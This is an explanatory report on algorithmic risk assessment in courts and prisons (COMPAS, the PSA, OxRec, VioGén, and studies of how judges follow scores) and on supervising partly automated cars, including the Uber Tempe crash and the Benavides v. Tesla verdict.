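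- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Its developer designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply consistently. The court allows judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. But if a low score helps one offender avoid prison, a similar offender with a high score may go to prison for not having a low one. To clarify the rule, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An outsider reading a judge's written reasons would struggle to tell which the judge had done.

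Northpointe defended its secrecy about COMPAS by calling the tool a trade secret. A state can still test it by comparing scores with what people later did, and New York's study reported 71% accuracy. Such testing is a fair defence of COMPAS as a whole, but it does not help a defendant who suspects a mistake in his own score.

David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, objected that judges did not know which population COMPAS compared a defendant with. Justice Shirley Abrahamson reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but her colleagues refused it. She also cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. If that result holds generally, using COMPAS makes court decisions less transparent without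 making predictions more accurate.

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The State of Wisconsin (2017) replied that the issue was too new, because the only other court to have examined it in detail was Indiana's highest court, which had reached the same conclusion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Two kinds of fairness

The warning about minority offenders came partly from an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as higher-risk, and more likely to wrongly rate White defendants as low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

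A tool can make such unequal errors even if its scores mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score are arrested again. The tool is then equally calibrated for both groups. Suppose also that 40% of the first group are arrested again overall, compared with 20% of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
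|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High marks | 600 | 200 |
| High mark, arrested again | 360 | 120 |
| High mark, not arrested again | 240 | 80 |
| Low mark, arrested again | 40 | 80 |
| Low mark, not arrested again | 360 | 720 |

Among people who are not arrested again, the tool gives a high score to 240 of 600 in the first group (40%) and 80 of 800 in the second (10%). Among those who are arrested again, it gives a low score to 10% in the first group and 40% in the second.

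The conflict is general. If p is a group's base rate, v the share of its high marks that prove right, and m the share of future arrests that the tool misses, then its false positive rate is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose the share of people who will be arrested differs between two groups, but high marks are right equally often in both, and the tool misses the same share of those who will be arrested. The false positive rate, which is the share of people who will not be arrested but are given high marks anyway, must then differ too, unless every high mark is right or the tool gives no high marks to people who will be arrested. Officials could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but a high mark would then indicate a different chance of arrest in each group.

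Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more. A judge cannot, because she sees one defendant's score at a time. If legislators and the agency buying the tool don't choose, the developer does. More data will not settle the question. The base rates may also reflect heavier policing of one group.

Lovins and Magnuson found that the PSA ranked people by their risk of arrest about equally well within each racial group they tested. This third measure is useful, but a tool can rank people equally well within two groups and still give far more high scores to harmless people in one of them.

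### Tools in use in 2026

Courts still use short, public lists of factors. Lovins and Magnuson recommended in January 2026 that Multnomah keep the PSA, although it predicted poorly for people facing felony charges. New York City uses a different tool with eight factors. The city's Criminal Justice Agency updated the tool's data in March and lets the public see how each factor counts, according to the agency's *Updating the Data* (2026). In some places, software now adds up the score. The *PSA Scoring App* combines the PSA with the county's own table in a single report, so a judge may receive the prediction and the local policy together.

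In 2018, the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, a tool developed by researchers at Oxford, to estimate the risk of reoffending when advising judges and prosecutors. OxRec uses information about a person's circumstances as well as their criminal record. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* reports that the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security classed it as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act.

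In February 2026 the Inspectorate revealed that formulas in OxRec, one of the algorithms, had been swapped. According to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, OxRec had never predicted accurately, and the error led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. The probation service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, so the error could have affected roughly 11,000 recommendations a year. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* reports that OxRec often set the risk too low, particularly for drug users and people with serious mental illness. The Inspectorate also warned that some of its variables could lead to discrimination.

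The probation service paused OxRec that month. According to the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026), part of the Dutch justice ministry, the service maintained that its algorithms were not decisive and served its advisers as a "mirror" for their own judgement. But in years of use, the advisers' judgement had not exposed the swapped formulas. An adviser who sees a surprisingly low score can easily assume that something about the person explains it. To find the fault, someone had to compare the software with the formulas it was supposed to use, or its predictions with what large numbers of people later did.

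## What judges do with risk scores

American judges are usually free to disregard a risk tool's recommendation, and many do. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues studied how often judges follow these tools in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the research institute RAND. They found that when a pretrial tool recommends release, 15% of judges follow it less than 40% of the time and 22% follow it more than 70% of the time. A defendant's chance of release can therefore depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

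Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it does to criminal history and the grade of the charge. A judge's age, former occupation and area also helped to predict how often she followed the tool, but the traits the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

The judges who most often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as the judges who least often followed it, but defendants before the two groups reoffended at similar rates. If the groups handled similar cases, the second group's extra detention did not improve public safety.

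Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the risk assessment tool's recommendations. The RAND figures cover only recommendations to release, so both results may be right.

### Where officials rarely change the result

Officials in Spain seem to override the computed result far less often. Police there use the VioGén system to estimate the danger to women who report violent partners. The risk level determines the protection each woman gets, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. An officer can raise the level, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external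 audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision.

Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which rates inmates as low, medium or high risk. Staff draw on the rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, staff change RisCanvi's results in fewer than 5% of cases.

These figures don't establish how much power the software has. The VioGén study is more than a decade old, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government has refused to allow outside audits of the algorithm. Officials who dislike a result can also change the information they enter, which a count of overrides would miss. Esthappan cites research in which court officers did this to get scores closer to their own assessments.

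Martínez Cristóbal attributes professionals' deference to VioGén and RisCanvi to automation bias. It is hard to believe that staff leave RisCanvi's results unchanged because those results are usually right. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for Catalonia's justice department, found that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high-risk rating to only 19% of inmates who later reoffended. The other 81% were rated medium or low risk, and staff who rarely change a result probably correct few of those ratings.

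Staff who keep the computed rating also accept the developer's choice of model. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built alternative models from data on thousands of prison releases in Catalonia. They found that equally accurate models can rate the same inmate differently, though the models disagreed much less than they could have in theory. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest of the competing ratings.

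The difference in jobs probably explains part of the contrast with American judges. A police officer or prison employee works in a hierarchy and has to fill in the form, while a judge's role is to decide independently.

### Agreement is not influence

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that separates a tool's influence on a judge from mere agreement between them. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and no scores or recommendation if it was odd. In both groups, the judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

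*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw the printout and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The counts also show which decisions moved.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
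|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The recommendation made cash bail more likely for some defendants and less likely for others. These shifts almost cancelled out, so an administrator who looked only at the overall bail rate would conclude that the tool had no effect. Imai and colleagues also found some evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

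### A recommendation without new information

The Dane County printout contained both the scores and the recommendation, so the trial can't show which mattered. Kentucky introduced scores and recommendations at different times, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses that gap to measure the effect of the recommendations alone.

From March 2011, Kentucky's tool gave each defendant up to 24 points. A pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one, according to the formula reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Judges saw only the resulting category: low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

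In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The formula for calculating the risk scores stayed the same. Defendants who can't pay money bail stay in jail. In 2018 a Kentucky man facing drug and gun charges spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a judge had set.

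Just before the law, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. Albright compared the change in these decisions with the change in decisions about high-risk defendants, and found that the law increased lenient decisions by about 50%.

Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. Those with 13 points gained a recommendation, while those with 14 did not. But the two groups also had different risk labels, so judges may already have treated them differently. She therefore subtracted the gap that existed before the law. As an invented example, suppose 25% of defendants with 13 points and 20% of those with 14 avoided money bail before the law, and 34% and 20% did afterwards. The gap grew from 5 percentage points to 14, so the law's effect was 9 percentage points, a 36% increase on the original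 25%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. As a further check, she looked at defendants facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these defendants are low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

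If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have had little effect, because the risk level was already available. Albright's explanation is that it made a lenient decision less costly to the judge. Let p be the chance that a defendant misses court or is arrested again, C the cost to the judge if that happens after she has been lenient, and D the cost, as she sees it, of keeping him in jail. In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge is lenient if

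pC < D.

Suppose p is 0.2, C is 10 and D is 1.5. Then pC is 2, which is more than D, so she sets money bail. If she can point to the legislature's recommendation when something goes wrong, C might fall to 7. Then pC is 1.4, which is less than D, so she releases him without money bail, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

C matters so much because, as McKay points out, a judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient. If she detains a man who would have come to every hearing, nobody finds out.

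The Kentucky results are strong evidence that a recommendation can influence judges beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that it does so by shielding them from blame. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or because it was a convenient default. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. That result fits any of these explanations, and the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

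### Effects that faded

Albright's data end in 2013, and the early effect of a reform may not last. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the same Kentucky law before Albright did. According to Esthappan, Stevenson found that judges' use of the risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' initial support for the tool waned.

A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society examines risk tools in Kentucky and in Virginia, where judges use one in sentencing. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but adopting them had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

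Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia further in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The scores led judges there to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that the tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge may understand the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment.

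These findings are compatible with Albright's. Her main estimate covers defendants near a cut-off in the first two years, and money bail decisions don't always change who is in jail, because some defendants pay. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the wider research, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Do overrides help?

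Ignoring a tool could benefit defendants and the public if judges have information that it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether researchers assume that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

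Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by comparing judges. The court assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose one judge releases 70% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 12% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, and 14% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate for a judge who released all of them would be 15%. That is the estimated rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score.

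The researchers repeat this for many cut-offs, then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. For example, they compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge therefore can't look better or worse merely because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers.

By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

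The estimates even suggest that the judges detained the wrong people on average. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If they had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. For both figures to be right, the rate among the detained 17% would have to be

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17,

or about 9%, well below the rate among the people they released. This result is fragile, however. If the rate for all defendants were really 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the detained group's rate would be about 21%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is sturdier, because it held up when the researchers changed how they projected the trend and which kinds of misconduct they counted.

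The better judges seem to have made better use of information outside the score. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges did not override the score less often than the others, and they were no more experienced. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

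A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the tool could not reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy. Judges' performance was fairly consistent, though, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves of the study period.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan reports a much lower figure for New York City in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). He estimates that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He counts a judge only if unusual preferences combined with accurate predictions can't explain her decisions, so a judge he doesn't count can still do worse than an algorithm.

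### Why the Dane County trial gives a different answer

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions in Dane County. They also found that always following the PSA would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw its results. Replacing the judge with a large language model would have been worse too.

The researchers count two kinds of mistakes. They can observe when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, but not when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Because the trial was random, though, the groups with and without the printout should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If one group has one more of these people per hundred cases on a signature bond, it must have one fewer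 facing needless cash bail. The trial can therefore show whether the printout changed the total number of mistakes, even though nobody knows that total.

Without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 218 people who missed court and 487 who did not, out of 943. With it, the judge gave them to 221 who missed court and 484 who did not, out of 948. Giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court became about 0.2 percentage points more common, and denying one to someone who would have attended became about 0.6 points more common. The combined increase of 0.8 points could easily be chance, but a trial of this size could also have missed a real change of several points.

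The same tool can perform better than judges in Angelova and colleagues' test and worse than judges in Ben-Michael and colleagues' test. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released on a signature bond.

| Who decides | Cash bail orders | Needless orders | Missed hearings after a signature bond | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, with the judge's bail rate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
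| Tool, with the county's cut-off | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 |

The tool identifies risky defendants better than the judge does, so it makes fewer mistakes when it recommends bail as often as the judge imposes it. It makes more mistakes than the judge when the county sets a strict cut-off, because it then recommends bail for many people who would have come to court. Something like this may have happened in Dane County, where the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge, without seeing the recommendation, imposed it in 25%. The total counts missed hearings and needless bail equally, so a county that considers missed hearings much worse could prefer the strict cut-off.

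The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, which the prosecutor almost never attended. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. More information gives a judge a better chance of spotting something the tool has missed, but the two studies also covered different tools and decisions.

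Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most of the judges they studied should have followed the tool more closely. But the researchers never observed those judges working without the tool, so the results can't show whether having it improved their decisions.

### How judges talk about scores

Seeing a score can also change how much weight a person gives to risk. For *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. In the pretrial task, people who saw a risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, the assessment made people more cautious, which reduced government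 aid by 8.3%. A score can therefore improve predictions while leading people to give less weight to other things they are supposed to consider, such as the harm of jailing someone. Judges may be less susceptible, because weighing these things is their job.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. They often described hearings of around five minutes, with little information and sometimes no defence lawyer. A judge he calls Brown said that he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score, but that scores help him most when he has had no time to read the file. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores useful, but middling scores much less so.

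Many judges disregarded scores they disagreed with. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long criminal record had given him a high score. She thought the score overstated the danger and rejected the recommended strict conditions. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not consider. Both decisions may have been sensible, but her own view of the offence determined each outcome.

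Judges also used scores to defend decisions they expected to be unpopular. Several feared ending up in the news if someone they released committed a crime. Judge Hall said that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he sometimes cited a favourable score to justify release. Albright suspects that scores protect judges in Kentucky from blame in the same way. When a score didn't support their decision, judges habitually said they were deciding "despite the" score and briefly explained why.

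Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively, often to justify punitive conditions. Judges suffer politically if they release someone with a high score who is then arrested, but not if they detain someone with a low score. A tool that recommends release more often may therefore change little, because judges can ignore it without political risk.

The interviews can't show how often any of this happens, because the judges volunteered and may not know or admit what influenced their decisions. Fear of blame evidently doesn't always stop judges from going against the tool. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released more than half of the people it recommended detaining.

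### When a score makes a difference

A score can constrain a judge, change her mind, protect her from blame or have no effect. Judges are most likely to ignore scores when they have strong views about the charge, when departing from the score has no consequences for them, and when the officials who promoted the tool lose interest. Training judges when a tool is launched is unlikely to be enough to keep them using it, given how quickly use of Kentucky's tool fell.

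A risk score is more likely to persuade a judge when she is short of time and the score is extreme, which is also when she is least able to notice a mistake in it. On a rushed morning, a high score caused by someone else's conviction in the defendant's file would look to Judge Brown like any other high score.

A risk score can shield a judge from blame if it comes with an official recommendation that she can cite in public and she has reason to fear the public's reaction. This applies most obviously to elected judges. Policymakers can use this protection to encourage release, as Kentucky did, but a recommendation to detain would presumably protect judges in the same way.

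A score constrains people only when rules or routines attach consequences to it. VioGén's levels come with set protection measures, so an officer who leaves the level unchanged also chooses those measures. Kentucky went further with a separate programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025) estimates that the programme cut the total time arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and there was no statistically significant increase in new arrests.

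For each additional missed court date, the arrested population spent 26 fewer days in jail. The officials who designed the programme had decided in advance to release every eligible defendant, and no judge had to take the blame for a release.

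## Driving with a system that the driver must supervise

A driver supervising an automated system may have only a few seconds to notice that something is wrong, and she has to act before the car reaches whatever is ahead. She can't first ask a question or put off the decision, as a judge who doubts a risk score can.

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, divides driving automation into six levels.

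| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with the system handling either steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
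| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, engineers speak of an automated driving system.

Level 2 and Level 3 differ in whether the driver or the system must notice trouble, though the car may steer the same way at both. At Level 2, the driver must supervise throughout because the system can fail without warning. At Level 3, she may look away and read a message, provided that she can respond when the system alerts her to take over. A Level 3 system must therefore detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to alert her. If it classifies a foggy road as clear, it won't issue an alert, and the driver will have no reason to look up.

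### Taking back control

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h (about 30.6 metres per second) when its system reaches a limit and sounds an alert. The driver must look up, understand the scene and act. The times for the first three steps below are invented, and the last step assumes hard braking on a dry road.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up | 1 second | 31 m |
| Understands the scene | 3 seconds | 92 m |
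| Moves to the pedal and brakes | 1 second | 31 m |
| Comes to a stop | 3.4 seconds | 52 m |
| Total | 8.4 seconds | About 205 m |

In general, a driver who needs t seconds before she brakes will stop after

vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. If she needs ten seconds, the car covers about 306 metres before it even begins to slow.

A driver can put her hands on the wheel within a second and still not know whether the next lane is free, so a fast takeover may be a bad one. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes takeovers in Uber's self-driving test programme. In a routine one, the operator took the controls three seconds after an alert. A car at 110 km/h travels 92 metres in that time. In another, the operator took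 over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and steered into a parked car. These operators were employees trained to take over, so ordinary drivers might well be slower.

How much notice the driver gets depends on which of the system's limits has been reached. Uber's software sounded an early alert when a car was about to leave the area the company had mapped, and began to slow the car if the operator did nothing. When a sensor failed, the alert sounded only as the software disengaged. A sudden hazard may leave even less time. If a car travelling at 110 km/h first detects a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, it will reach her in 1.6 seconds. Asking the driver to take over can work for a motorway exit, but the system must brake by itself for a pedestrian in the road.

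### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber wanted its software to drive without supervision eventually, but during testing an operator had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, much like a driver at Level 2. The operator that night was Rafaela Vasquez.

The car was travelling at about 45 mph. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

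| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
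| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so the software registered an emergency but withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

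Uber had programmed the software to withhold braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would need very hard braking. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to make the impact less severe.

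That one-second pause probably mattered a great deal. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. With the full braking that police measured on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken effect instantly. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from her.

Uber's modified Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the braking system could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's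 track test also found that a standard Volvo could avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. The company then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars.

Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds to one second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging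 program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It also cited Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. The others were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, when drugs may have impaired her judgement.

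In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, as WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reports. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR.

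### Attention over months of use

Vasquez had supervised test cars for about nine months and had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. While the car was moving on her last trip, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. Nothing happened then, but 23 minutes later the car hit Herzberg on the same stretch of road.

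Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Others probably went uncaught, because managers seldom checked the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. A strict rule, weeks of training and the threat of dismissal therefore did not keep everyone watching the road. The records don't show whether attention declined as operators gained experience, because nobody measured how often they looked away in their first weeks.

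Ordinary owners have less training and no supervisor. The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and their overreliance on Level 2 systems helped cause crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

Driver monitoring is the usual remedy for inattention, but its value depends largely on what the system does when the driver stops paying attention. Uber already had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Afterwards the company installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to the operator's supervisor when the operator has looked away for several seconds. It also went back to having a second employee in the car.

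Her last trip suggests how much the length of that delay matters. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, but only seven of those looks lasted three seconds or more, so a chime set to three seconds would not have sounded for the other 16. Investigators calculated that she had to brake hard no later than about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A three-second chime would have sounded three seconds before impact, leaving her about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake. A two-second chime would have sounded a second earlier, leaving her about two seconds, but it would also sound more often when drivers glance at a mirror or the speedometer, and they might learn to ignore it.

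Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers since 2024. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring will not activate if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers.

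Such cases show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it works, because a driver who looks up at a chime and brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar drivers with and without the monitoring, or with different delays, over months of ordinary use.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing with her beside the Tahoe.

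Tesla argued that McGee was to blame, and it had won with a similar argument before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. The judge largely rejected Tesla's argument before the trial and let the main design-defect claims go to a jury.

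In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, divides this into about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A company with a minority of the fault can still owe a very large sum because punitive damages are meant to punish its conduct and aren't a share of the victims' losses.

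Tesla asked the trial court to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or amend the judgment. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

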